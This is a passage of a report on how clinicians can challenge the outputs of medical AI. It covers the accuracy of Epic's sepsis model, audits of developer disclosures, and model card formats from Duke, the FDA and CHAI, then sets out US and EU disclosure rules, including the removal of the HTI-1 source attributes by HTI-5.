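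Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% in Michigan. If none of them had a usable warning, the model's sensitivity among all Michigan patients with sepsis was about 42%, not 60%. If a patient arrived 40 minutes ago and has no alert, the doctor should first check whether the blood count is back.

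Results for similar patients can overturn the overall picture. At Tufts, the model looked like this by age:

| Age | Sepsis rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 0.7% | 35% | 99% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 2.7% | 59% | 91% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 7.0% | 67% | 68% | 14% |

In patients over 69, 14% of alerts were correct, compared with 23% in those under 34. The prevalence calculation predicts 27% and 3%, because sepsis is ten times as common in the older group. These predictions were wrong because the calculation applies the overall sensitivity and specificity to every group, when both actually varied with age. The model flagged about a third of older patients who never developed sepsis. The calculation is a fallback for when nobody has published results for the patient's group, and the 4% in the earlier table deserves the same caution.

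Performance also varies by location. For predicting sepsis within eight hours, Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care, where nearly all patients are at high risk and so are harder for the model to tell apart. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Tuttle and colleagues found large differences by sex or race beyond those explained by the rate of sepsis.

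### What developers publish

Few products have had this much outside attention. For most, clinicians depend on what the developer has made public, and several teams have audited how much developers disclose.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the public FDA summaries of 691 devices authorised up to July 2023 and recorded whether each item was there. These were the gaps most relevant to the six questions:

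| Item | Summaries without it |
|---|---|
| Demographics of the people tested | 95.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 93.8% |
| Results by sex, age, race or another subgroup | 91.3% |
| Number of sites | 81.6% |
| Sensitivity | 76.0% |
| Whether the data were prospective or retrospective | 55.9% |
| Sample size | 53.3% |
| Study design | 46.7% |

Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. Only six devices had data from a randomised trial. Some of the missing figures are less worrying because the list includes scanners that use AI to produce sharper images, for which sensitivity may not be a sensible measure. The audit also covers only public summaries, and developers may have given more information to the FDA or their customers. Reporting of results by subgroup has improved: 19.3% of the devices authorised since 2021 had them, compared with 2.5% of earlier ones. In its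 non-binding draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA encourages developers to collect evidence on whether a device benefits demographic groups similarly.

The most recent count is less encouraging, though it measures something narrower. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered clinical trials linked to every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found trials for 34 devices, and only three of those measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Nine of the 34 trials had any subgroup analysis. The title slightly overstates the finding, because the researchers took trial numbers from links in the FDA's summary pages and would have missed any trial not linked there. Even so, a clinician who asks for evidence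 that a device improves patients' health should expect to hear that there is none.

There is less to audit in Europe. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (2024) scored 14 radiology products in the EU's second-highest risk class, using all the public documentation the researchers could find on company websites, in scientific papers and in EUDAMED. Each product was scored on 55 questions, with 1 point for full information, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the possible points, with a median of 29.1%. The documentation most often lacked information on the training data, ethical matters and the limits on where and in whom to use the product. All the questions counted equally, including those on consent and data protection, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a product's accuracy figures were missing.

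*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, from May 2026, suggests that little has changed. Its researchers had to rely largely on what companies told them, because detailed information on European products is not public. They describe EUDAMED as not yet filled and lacking validation details. Companies have had to register more of their devices since then, but more entries will not help clinicians judge accuracy unless they include validation results.

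A gap in the published results can support a challenge if the clinician describes it accurately. A clinician can fairly object that the developer has published no results for patients over 80, and the developer can answer that. Saying that the system doesn't work in those patients would be making a claim that nobody has tested. Figures that a clinician can't find may still exist, so it helps to ask first. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the model's full formula is available to administrators on their own systems and that its accuracy measurements are on a website for customers, so a nurse may be unable to find figures that a colleague in informatics can easily open.

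### Arguing from group figures to one patient

A colleague who objects that averages give no information about an individual patient is partly right. If 14% of sepsis alerts are correct, a clinician can't tell from that figure whether a particular alert is one of them.

But if the colleague rejects the accuracy figures because they describe a group, the same objection removes the reason for acting on the alert. An alert deserves attention only because patients with high scores have, as a group, developed sepsis more often than other patients in the past.

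The figures give a starting estimate, which the clinician adjusts for everything else known about the patient. The estimate improves as the group more closely resembles the patient, until the group becomes too small to be reliable. For example, the 35% sensitivity in patients under 34 at Tufts comes from 19 flagged cases out of 54, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 49%.

Group figures are most persuasive against a rule that applies to everyone. If a protocol requires antibiotics after every alert and 14% of alerts are correct, staff will treat about seven patients for each one with sepsis. A clinician can object to that protocol without evidence about any particular patient, but would usually need such evidence to object to a single alert.

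Direct clinical evidence should outweigh the starting estimate when it is specific, someone has checked it, and the system could not have taken it into account. The clearest case is evidence that an input was wrong. Another case is a finding that exists only at the bedside or in free text, since version 2 works from structured data such as vital signs, laboratory values and medication records. Evidence that the score already includes should count for much less. For example, a doctor who sees an alert, notices the fast heart rate and becomes more confident of sepsis has probably counted the heart rate twice.

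Clinicians should also need less evidence to act without an alert than to dismiss one. Dutta and colleagues cite research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% increase in mortality, and even the revised model misses a large share of cases at the thresholds in the table. An impression that the patient "looks fine" is weak grounds for ignoring an alert, because clinicians miss sepsis too.

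Suppose version 2 flags a 76-year-old woman the day after a knee replacement. The hospital uses the standard copy with a threshold of 25, and her score is 31. The Tufts figures for patients over 69 give a starting estimate of about a one in seven chance that the alert is correct. The nurse checks the inputs and sees a platelet count of 60, down from 210 the day before, which could indicate organ failure. But the woman has no fever, her blood pressure is normal, and the sample came from the arm with her drip, which may have diluted it. The nurse could tell the doctor, "About six in seven of these alerts are false at her age, and this one may be based on a bad sample. I'd like to repeat the count before we start antibiotics, and I'll check her again in half an hour."

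The repeat sample tests the objection. If the platelets come back at 205 and the next score falls below 25, the diluted sample very probably caused the alert. If the count is still 60, the nurse's explanation has failed, and the woman needs urgent assessment for sepsis, regardless of the average for her age group.

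## What labels and model cards contain and whether they help clinicians

The nurse in that example could say how often alerts are false at the patient's age only because Tufts researchers had published the figures and somebody had found them. Labels and model cards are supposed to spare clinicians that search. This section compares three standard formats in detail: the Model Facts label from Duke University, an example card from the FDA, and the applied model card from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of hospitals, universities and technology companies.

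### Three formats

Model Facts is the oldest of these. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a model that predicted, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. Its developers wanted it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. During planning, somebody asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care, and the team couldn't immediately see what harm that might do. They then remembered the pneumonia model that had rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

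The label fits on one page and borrows its layout from the panels on food and medicines. The example label, for a sepsis model, has unusually concrete warnings. Clinicians should not use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation, and it should not assign treatment automatically.

The label has grown since then. Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Model Facts* (2025) has about 50 fields and a table. It opens with the model's name, where it is used, the approval date, last update and version, and the developer's name, phone number and email address. The next fields cover what the model predicts, for whom, when and from which data. The performance table has separate rows for the training data, three kinds of local test, an external test and the target population. The label then lists steps to ensure fairness, directions for use,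 warnings, plans for monitoring, and links to trials and publications. The other two formats lack one of its warning fields, "Discontinue use if". The institute's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* indicates that it expanded the label to fit a US rule on health record software. The rule's list of 31 "source attributes" is now in dispute.

The example model card in the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 starts with the device's name, version, date and model architecture, followed by its regulatory status and file number. It then describes the intended users, intended use, indications, instructions, inputs and outputs, and how far the device automates a decision. The section on performance and limitations covers accuracy with confidence intervals, known biases and failure modes, and any patient groups that the data represent poorly. The last fields cover risks, updates, monitoring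 and the training data.

The FDA does not require a model card, and warns developers not to treat its example as a template. The guidance is still a draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put finishing it on a second-tier list. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that finishing the guidance had become a top priority for the following 12 months.

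CHAI (2024) drafted its model card with people from the Mayo Clinic, Duke, Microsoft and the imaging company Aidoc, among others. CHAI's *Applied Model Card Template* (2024) starts with the product, developer, version, release date and a contact for reporting problems. It then covers the intended use and workflow, the users and patients, "cautioned out-of-scope settings and use cases", warnings and a clinical risk level. A long section headed "Trust Ingredients" covers the data, maintenance, security and any foundation model in the product. Developers report results for usefulness, fairness and safety, using measures they choose themselves.

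| Item | Model Facts | FDA example card | CHAI card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Date | Approval and last update | Creation or last update | Release |
| Intended use | Yes | Yes, with indications | Yes, with workflow |
| Exclusions | Inappropriate settings and decisions | Spread across limitations, test data and risks | Out-of-scope settings and uses |
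| Performance | Fixed table, with local results | Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values | Measures the developer chooses |
| Known risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contact for problems | Phone and email | No | Phone or email |
| Hospital's alert threshold | No | No | No |
| Unique device identifier | No | No | No |

The FDA's card does not name the developer or a contact. This matters less while the card stays inside a device's public summary, which must name the company and a contact person. If a hospital copied only the card into its own system, the copy would lack both.

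The missing threshold is a bigger problem, because clinicians who don't know which threshold their hospital uses can't tell which accuracy figures apply. Duke's table gives the positive predictive value at a sensitivity of 60%, and the sensitivity at a positive predictive value of 20%. These fixed points make it easy to compare two models, but the figures apply to a hospital's alerts only if the hospital runs the model at one of those points.

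None of the formats has a field for the share of cases that the software refuses to analyse, although the FDA explains in the same guidance why this matters. The FDA's example is two phone apps for detecting a skin disease, identical except that one rejects more pictures as poor quality. The app that rejects more will probably look more accurate, because some of the rejected pictures were simply hard cases. If 100 patients have the disease, and the app rejects 20 of their pictures and flags 72 of the remaining 80, the developer could truthfully report a sensitivity of 90%, though only 72 of the 100 patients got the right answer.

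### Two completed cards

Filling in a template can reveal gaps that are hard to see when it is blank. CHAI's completed example describes BriefCase-Triage, Aidoc's software for flagging head CT scans with suspected bleeding inside the skull. CHAI says the example is illustrative and was still under review.

Much of the card would help a clinician challenge the software. It lists the version (V2), the release date (May 2022), and the name, phone number and email address of a contact at Aidoc. According to the card, the software is only for prioritizing scans of patients aged 18 and over, and the preview images are not for diagnosis. With that information, a doctor could settle an argument like the one over the 15-year-old in about a minute.

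The accuracy figures need more careful reading. Aidoc reports a sensitivity of 96.15% and a specificity of 94.83% in 220 scans from five US sites. Those percentages imply 104 scans with bleeding and 116 without, so nearly half showed a bleed, and 94% of flags were correct. In a department where 10% of head scans show a bleed, the same sensitivity and specificity would make about 67% of flags correct, and where 5% do, about half. Aidoc lists positive predictive value (the share of flags that are correct) among the study's measures on the card, but gives no figure for it and doesn't mention how common bleeding was.

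Aidoc wrote "None" under "Known biases or ethical considerations", but also reports that it had no data on the race of the study's patients, and that accuracy did not differ significantly by age, gender or location. A developer without data on race can't know of a racial bias, but a reader may well take "None" to mean that someone checked for bias and found none. The result for age, gender and location is also weak evidence, because the software made only ten errors in the study (four missed bleeds and six false alarms), too few to reveal a difference unless it was very large.

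Aidoc describes the risk of a missed bleed as extra time for the radiologist. It doesn't mention the patient, whose scan may wait longer in the queue.

The FDA's completed card has different weaknesses. It describes fictional software that screens for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart muscle, from an electrocardiogram. The indications cover patients over 22. The software was never tested in patients with pacemakers, but this appears only much further down, in the validation study's exclusion criteria. A doctor who stopped at the indications would think the software suitable for a 60-year-old with a pacemaker.

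The most readable passage in the FDA's example is in the public summary around the card. It shows that if 20% of patients have Disease X, the software correctly flags about 168 of every 1,000 patients and wrongly flags about 136. The card also omits the summary's results by race, age, hospital and type of recording device.

### Design choices

The case for a one-page label is that clinicians have little time. Sendak and colleagues accepted that the label would not be comprehensive and linked it to publications for the details. But Duke's format shows how hard it is to keep a label short once regulators, purchasers and researchers all want something added.

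The FDA reports research showing that people find a digital card easier to digest if they can open each section as they need it. Its own public summaries are PDFs, which can't do this, so it encourages developers to use expandable labels elsewhere when they can. It is hard to decide what these labels should show first. For someone who doubts an output, they should probably start with the version, the patients and decisions the system is not for, and the contact, because the reader can use these to decide whether to read further.

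A second choice is whether to show information beside the output or put it behind a link. Text on the screen reaches people who would never click, but it takes up space on every patient's screen, and staff soon stop noticing it. A compromise would be to keep the label behind a link and show a line of it only when it matters, such as "Not tested in patients with pacemakers" next to the result of a patient who has one. Neither arrangement works well for a case Sendak and colleagues raise, in which the output arrives by text message and the recipient may not realise that a model was involved.

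The formats also have different readers. Model Facts is for the clinician who receives the output. CHAI expects people to use its card mainly during procurement or to keep track of the AI systems in a hospital, so the card includes fields that a purchasing committee needs but a nurse using the output doesn't, such as security accreditation and funding. The developer could maintain one set of facts and produce a short version for clinicians and a long one for the committee, so hospitals don't have to choose between them.

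Model cards are easier to use if they are data and not just text. CHAI released the files for its card on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in January 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source*. CHAI's *Applied Model Card* page still describes the card as a draft, but developers can now fill it in through an online form, and anyone can read the published cards in a registry. HL7's draft guide for health records now includes Aidoc's card, in CHAI's format, as an example of a file that software can attach to an AI result.

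If the model card were machine-readable, a record system could compare its version with the version on an output and warn the clinician if they differ. A PDF on a website doesn't allow this automatic check, and it may describe last year's release. But a machine-readable format wouldn't improve the card's contents, and software would pass on Aidoc's "None" just as it would a detailed answer.

CHAI recommends updating the model card, with each update tied to the software's revision number, whenever the directions for use change, a new risk emerges, the main results shift significantly, or the developer makes a structural change such as switching foundation models. It also suggests that users ask for an updated card every year. If the product is built on another company's model, that model could change well before the year is up, and a developer who doesn't know about the change has no reason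 to issue a new card.

Sendak and colleagues want every hospital to have its own label with its own results, much as hospitals keep local data on antibiotic resistance. They also want a committee to approve each label, as hospitals do with medicines. Local labelling is the most demanding of the design choices and perhaps the most valuable for accuracy figures, given how much the sepsis model's results varied between hospitals. A small hospital may have too few cases to produce reliable figures, in which case results from a similar hospital would be better than none.

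### What clinicians ask for

The interview study by Mingels, which also covered limits built into software, is the most direct evidence on what clinicians want from a label. The participants were eight clinicians in internal medicine, oncology, gastroenterology, cardiology and radiology, all at academic or specialist centres, and eight AI experts who had built AI for healthcare or helped to introduce it. Near the end of each interview, which lasted 30 minutes to an hour, participants saw three descriptions of the same prediction model: a model card in the format Google introduced for developers, a Model Facts label, and TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models in journals.

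Clinicians most wanted to know whose data had trained the model, so they could compare those people with their own patient. One asked whether a model trained only on patients with a certain stage of lymph node involvement would still suit a patient at the next stage. Others wanted to see which groups, such as pregnant women, had been left out of the training data.

They found the AUC hard to use. Several preferred sensitivity and specificity at a relevant threshold, or the number of false positives and false negatives. One said of such measures, "I can't immediately say whether it's good or not". The complaint is reasonable, but no label can fully resolve it, because whether a figure is good enough depends on what happens to the patient after a false alarm or a missed case.

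Participants liked the first page of Model Facts best and Google's model card least. They also found gaps in what Model Facts reported, including the size of the training data and the inclusion and exclusion criteria, which TRIPOD-AI covered better. Most wanted the information always available in the clinical software, with a summary first and details on request.

Clinicians do not always ask for the information that would help them most. Some wanted to know how many patients were in the training data, as a sign of how reliable the model was. Epic's original sepsis model had a huge training set and still performed poorly at Michigan. Results from an independent test would have been a much better guide than the size of the training set.

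The study is small, and busy clinicians are probably underrepresented. Mingels invited 26 clinicians, of whom eight declined for lack of time and ten gave no reason. Everyone saw the formats in the same order, which may have affected their preferences. Nobody saw the FDA's or CHAI's card, and the low opinion of Google's card may not apply to those cards because Google's format was meant for developers.

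*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a European interview study, also reports that clinicians lack training, time and relevant information from manufacturers, and that model cards are not yet widely used. The researchers propose compulsory, standardised documents like the leaflet in a box of medicine. They warn that without these, some clinicians may refuse to use AI for fear of liability.

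### Whether the information changes decisions

No trial seems to have tested whether a label makes clinicians better at challenging an AI system's outputs. Such a trial would give a label to some clinicians and not others, then compare how often each group objected to wrong outputs and to correct ones. Several randomised trials tested the Drug Facts boxes that inspired Duke's label. Sendak and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their own label needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption, and Mingels found that it had still not been thoroughly tested.

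Researchers have tested explanations of individual outputs more often than labels or model cards. The 2023 JAMA study of deliberately biased AI was an early sign that such explanations may not protect clinicians from being misled.

An experiment with 86 intensive care doctors was also discouraging. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, each doctor chose doses of two drugs for 16 patient cases. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no extra information, the doses other doctors had prescribed, an AI suggestion, or an AI suggestion with a simple explanation of which factors had mattered most. The AI suggestion strongly affected prescriptions, but adding the explanation did not increase its influence.

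The same doctors also rated how useful they found the explanations, and these ratings did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions. This is a good reason to be careful with interviews and surveys about labels, since clinicians can like a format that doesn't change what they do.

Error rates are closer to what a label provides. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 experiment, 175 university students played the role of clinicians and checked tissue samples made up of dark and light cells for signs of an invented disease. First, 64 were told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, 52 were told that it was right 80% of the time, and 59 were told nothing about its accuracy. The researchers conclude that warning people about errors makes them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. The participants were students with an average age of 18 doing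 a simple visual task, so the result may not hold for doctors. But a developer could easily write "misses one patient in five" next to "sensitivity 80%".

Experiments with doctors show why the error rate matters. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists made 24 classifications, first alone and then with AI advice. Correct advice raised their accuracy by 3 percentage points and incorrect advice lowered it by 7. If those averages held for other systems, advice would help on balance only if it was right more than 70% of the time. A dermatologist would therefore want to know whether the system's accuracy exceeds that rate in patients similar to their own.

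*Using Machine Learning to Predict the Duration of Atrial Fibrillation* found that cardiologists tended to trust their own experience when they disagreed with the model. The researchers suggest that even knowing the model was more accurate might not have changed their minds, and that cardiologists may also need to see how certain each prediction is.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. The researchers hadn't told the physicians whether the system had been validated, and think they probably assumed that it had been and that it made no errors. If so, labeling an unvalidated system "not yet validated" could correct a false belief.

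In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, the researchers told physicians that the AI was imperfect but withheld its accuracy. They did not want the figure to affect how readily physicians followed the system, and they thought that doctors in practice often don't know an AI's accuracy. This was sensible for their purpose, but it means the study can't show what physicians would have done with a label.

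A trial of labels would have to count unnecessary challenges as well as useful ones. Suppose a system produces 100 outputs, ten of them wrong, and a label raises the share of wrong outputs that clinicians challenge from 30% to 50%. They would catch two more errors. If the label also raised the share of correct outputs they challenge from 5% to 15%, they would make nine more unnecessary challenges. Whether the label was worthwhile would depend on how long a challenge takes and how much harm the two errors would have done.

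### Incomplete, unread or misunderstood

The best-documented problem with labels is missing information, as the audits of published FDA summaries and European products showed. The AI experts in the Mingels study said that developers often fill in the limitations section too vaguely, and that people without clinical training struggle to judge which limitations are critical. They suggested writing the warnings with clinicians and looking for misuse while users try out a prototype.

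A simple rule would fix part of this by having developers replace "None" with either "not tested" or "tested, no difference found", with the number of patients. A clinician could use either answer in a challenge.

There is little evidence that labels go unread, and nobody appears to have published data on how often clinicians open model cards. Clinicians in the Dutch interviews expected colleagues to skip disclaimers and references because "people don't have endless time", but this was only a prediction. Hospitals could easily measure the rate, since software can record how often someone opens a link. A low rate would not necessarily mean that labels go unused, because some clinicians may have studied the label during training, and a hospital committee may have checked it for everyone.

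Participants suggested putting the information inside the software and teaching it through practice sessions and e-learning. One clinician thought doctors would remember more if they could use the model on the day of the presentation. None of these would help much if the label was incomplete.

Some clinicians read a label and still misunderstand it. Mingels cites a study by Frey and colleagues in which users did not understand Model Facts, including its table of performance and validation results. This is serious because the table is the part clinicians most need when arguing about a system's accuracy, and Duke's 2025 version of Model Facts still includes one.

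Patient counts would probably be easier to follow than percentages. Suppose a row in Duke's table gives a prevalence of 7% and a positive predictive value of 20% at a sensitivity of 60%. The developer could add: "Of 1,000 patients, 70 will develop sepsis. The model flags 210 patients, of whom 42 develop sepsis, and misses 28." A nurse could read that aloud to a doctor without explaining any terms.

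Developers can also test whether readers understand a label before releasing it. If a developer relies on information to control a risk and chooses to evaluate its usability, the FDA recommends showing that users can find and apply the information. The FDA expects this to be harder when users have little training in interpreting models, when a decision is urgent, or when the model is updated repeatedly. A researcher could test this with the FDA's own example by giving doctors the completed card for Disease X and asking whether they can rely on the result for a 60-year-old patient with a pacemaker.

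## What developers must disclose, and what hospitals can require by contract

Developers' legal duty to issue a label is changing. In the United States, the federal rule requiring suppliers of health record software to describe their predictive tools to users ends on 28 December 2026. The European Union has adopted stricter duties, but for most medical AI they don't start until August 2028. For now, many hospitals that want this information will have to require it by contract.

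### The 31 source attributes

The American rule, HTI-1, dates from January 2024 and came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of the US health department that certifies health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. An ONC survey cited in the Federal Register (2025) found that 96% of hospitals had certified software in 2021.

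From 1 January 2025, certified software had to support a set of descriptions, called source attributes, for "predictive decision support interventions". According to ONC's *What New CDS Regulation Means for You* (2024), a leaflet for clinicians, the term covers any decision support tool that learned from training data, whatever its purpose. This includes tools that predict missed appointments and language models that draft notes.

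ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets out the 31 attributes in nine groups:

| Group | Attributes | Number | Relevance to a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Developer's name and contact details; who funded the tool; what value it produces; type of output | 4 | **Identity** (developer only) |
| Purpose | Intended use; intended patients; intended users; role in the decision | 4 | **Intended use** |
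| Cautioned use | Tasks, situations or populations to avoid; known risks, unsuitable settings and limitations | 2 | **Out-of-scope use** |
| Development and inputs | Who was in the training data; whether race, sex, age and similar variables are inputs; how representative the data are; their relevance to the setting | 4 | Whether the patient resembles the training data |
| Fairness | How the developer tried to make outputs fair; how it managed bias | 2 | Possible bias |
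| External validation | Where the test took place; who ran it; how representative its data were; how it worked | 4 | Independence of the evidence |
| Performance | Validity and fairness in data from the original source; the same two in outside data; studies of patient outcomes | 5 | Accuracy |
| Maintenance | How the developer monitors validity and fairness; results for both in local data | 4 | Accuracy at this hospital |
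| Updates | How and how often the developer updates the tool; how often it corrects performance | 2 | Update schedule, but **no revision date** |

None of the 31 attributes is a product name, a version number or a revision date. ONC did require release and revision dates for alerts that follow fixed rules, which had a separate list of 13 attributes. A nurse who opened every field for a sepsis model could therefore learn who developed it and how often they updated it, but not which release had produced the alert. Hospitals could add their own fields, and the version would have been the most useful addition.

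ONC let developers mark 11 of the 31 fields as unavailable, including all those on external validation, local results and the update schedule. In its leaflet, ONC advises clinicians to treat a missing answer as a signal about the tool's quality. The supplier of the record software had to fill in the fields only for tools it supplied itself. For tools the hospital built or bought elsewhere, the software had to include the fields, but the hospital had to find the answers.

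Clinicians didn't necessarily have access either. The regulation required access for "a limited set of identified users", and hospitals chose those users. ONC urged clinicians to tell their leaders and suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" The software could display the information directly or put it behind a link, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology society.

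### The dispute over HTI-5

ONC removed these requirements in a second rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication, according to its text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026). GAO, the audit office of Congress, gives the date as 28 December 2026 in its report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, with a few provisions taking effect on 1 January 2027.

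ONC had planned to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria, Healthcare Dive reported, but the final rule dropped 14 and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule still removed the source attributes. The deleted paragraphs, which Pennic (2026) lists in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, contain both sets of attributes, users' access to them, and the developer's duty to analyse and reduce the risks of its predictive tools.

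Some decision support requirements should remain, because ONC had proposed to keep the paragraphs containing them and Pennic does not list those paragraphs as deleted. Certified software must still let selected users switch on both rule-based and predictive tools. It must also let users give feedback on rule-based alerts and let the hospital export that feedback, along with the alert, action taken, user, date and location. Predictive tools never had an equivalent feedback requirement.

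HTI-5 allows developers to keep the attributes on screen, so the fields may remain after 28 December, but developers will not have to keep them up to date. A hospital that relies on them should export or copy the current entries before then, noting the date and the software release.

ONC gave most of its reasons in the December 2025 proposal. Developers had told it that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use source attributes during care. ONC also said it knew of no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened them, or that the requirement had led a hospital to remove a poor algorithm. In 2024 it had predicted that better sepsis models alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that the benefits were not appearing. It also cited the burden on developers and an executive order on removing barriers to AI. Developers of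 certified software complained that other technology companies selling similar tools faced no such rules, and ONC acknowledged that it lacked the power to treat them all alike.

The evidence that clinicians don't use the attributes is weak. The requirement had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to remove it, and the claim about clinicians' time rests on an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association, whose members develop record software and bore the cost. Low use at the bedside would also be expected, because the rule required access only for a limited set of users. But nobody has produced good evidence of a benefit either.

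ONC kept this position in the final rule. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the main readers had always been hospital governance, procurement and safety teams, rather than clinicians on a shift, and that these teams could use the attributes to judge a tool before buying it and later compare its performance with the supplier's promises.

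That reply is partly persuasive, because a committee may read a label once on behalf of several thousand staff, and a count of clicks at the bedside would miss most of the label's value. But ONC had said that it lacked evidence of use by administrators too, and the commenters' argument includes no count. The case would have been much stronger if a few hospitals had each described a tool they rejected because of its source attributes.

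The savings estimate is also weaker evidence than it looks. Pennic reports a present value of $1.55 billion, which is about $108 million a year continued indefinitely and discounted at 7%. The figure covers the whole rule, including about 20 changes to other criteria, so it doesn't isolate the cost of the attributes.

The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the final rule as a whole. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, had warned that removing model cards "would weaken trust in clinical AI". The California Attorney General (2026) opposed the removal and compared the cards to nutrition labels. HealthLeaders (2026) reported that the change would make hospitals' own governance more important.

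### What still applies in the United States

ONC argues that other regulators cover the same ground, which is true for medical devices. HTI-5 does not change FDA labelling requirements. Federal regulations on prescription devices require the manufacturer to give professionals the indications, hazards, contraindications and precautions, and to date the latest revision of that information. The revision date missing from HTI-1's list is therefore already compulsory for devices, although a model card is still voluntary.

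Many tools inside the health record are not devices in law. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
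3. It supports a health professional's decisions, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

Software that reads head scans fails the first condition, however well its developer documents it. A tool that suggests a lower drug dose could meet all four conditions if it shows the guideline and kidney function result it used, and how it combined them.

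The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. In its 2022 guidance, the agency expected exempt software to offer more than one option. It now does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that makes a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent alerts are still hard to fit within the exemption, because a clinician with only minutes to act can't realistically review the reasoning first.

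The fourth condition is useful to clinicians even though it gives them no personal right to information. A supplier that says its product is exempt is also claiming that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, so a clinician can ask to see that basis for a particular output. If the supplier gives an answer such as "the model is proprietary", the hospital has good reason to ask in writing how the product qualifies. The supplier might be relying on another exemption, or the product might need FDA authorisation that it doesn't have.

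Since 1 May 2025, the federal nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has required hospitals and other healthcare organisations that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. A federal court struck down the wider rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, but the ruling did not concern decision tools. In November 2026, Nonalgorithmic described the nondiscrimination rule as the only remaining federal minimum requirement for the many record-based tools that the FDA does not review.

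The duty does little to help someone who wants to challenge an output, because a hospital could meet it in full without telling clinicians a tool's version, threshold or accuracy. HTI-5 also makes compliance harder. One of the deleted attributes covered several of these inputs, including race, sex and date of birth, and without it a hospital has to ask each supplier about them. A doctor who suspects that a kidney score adjusts for race can still ask the hospital's compliance office, which should either know or be trying to find out.

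Patients who request their records under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, generally also have a right to the information used to generate a recommendation about their care, according to ONC's leaflet. Clinicians have a right to publicly discuss what they see in certified record software and to criticize its predictive tools. ONC's final rule does not list the condition that protects this freedom among those it changes. Neither right requires a supplier to create information that doesn't exist.

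### Duties in the European Union

The Medical Device Regulation, one of the two main laws that set developers' duties in Europe, has applied since May 2021. It requires a device's instructions for use to state the intended purpose, the target patients and intended users, the performance characteristics, the contraindications and remaining risks, and the date of issue or latest revision. They must also tell users to report serious incidents to the manufacturer and the national authority. The manufacturer must supply these instructions with the device but doesn't have to publish them. This partly explains why researchers who looked only at public documents found so little. A clinician should therefore ask the hospital for its copy before concluding that the information doesn't exist.

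The AI Act adds more for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body. Article 13 requires instructions that cover:

- the provider's identity and contact details;
- the intended purpose, and the accuracy that users can expect;
- foreseeable circumstances that could create risks;
- where appropriate, performance for specific groups of people;
- the input data that the system needs;
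- changes to the system that the provider planned in advance;
- maintenance, including software updates;
- how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs.

This is close to a full set of what a clinician needs, apart from the hospital's own settings.

Article 26 requires the hospital, as the "deployer", to use the system according to the instructions, monitor it, tell the provider about risks, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The hospital must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Article 14 requires providers to design systems so that those people can understand the system's limits. A doctor assigned to oversight who can't find out the system's version or intended use could fairly argue that the hospital has not provided the support the law requires.

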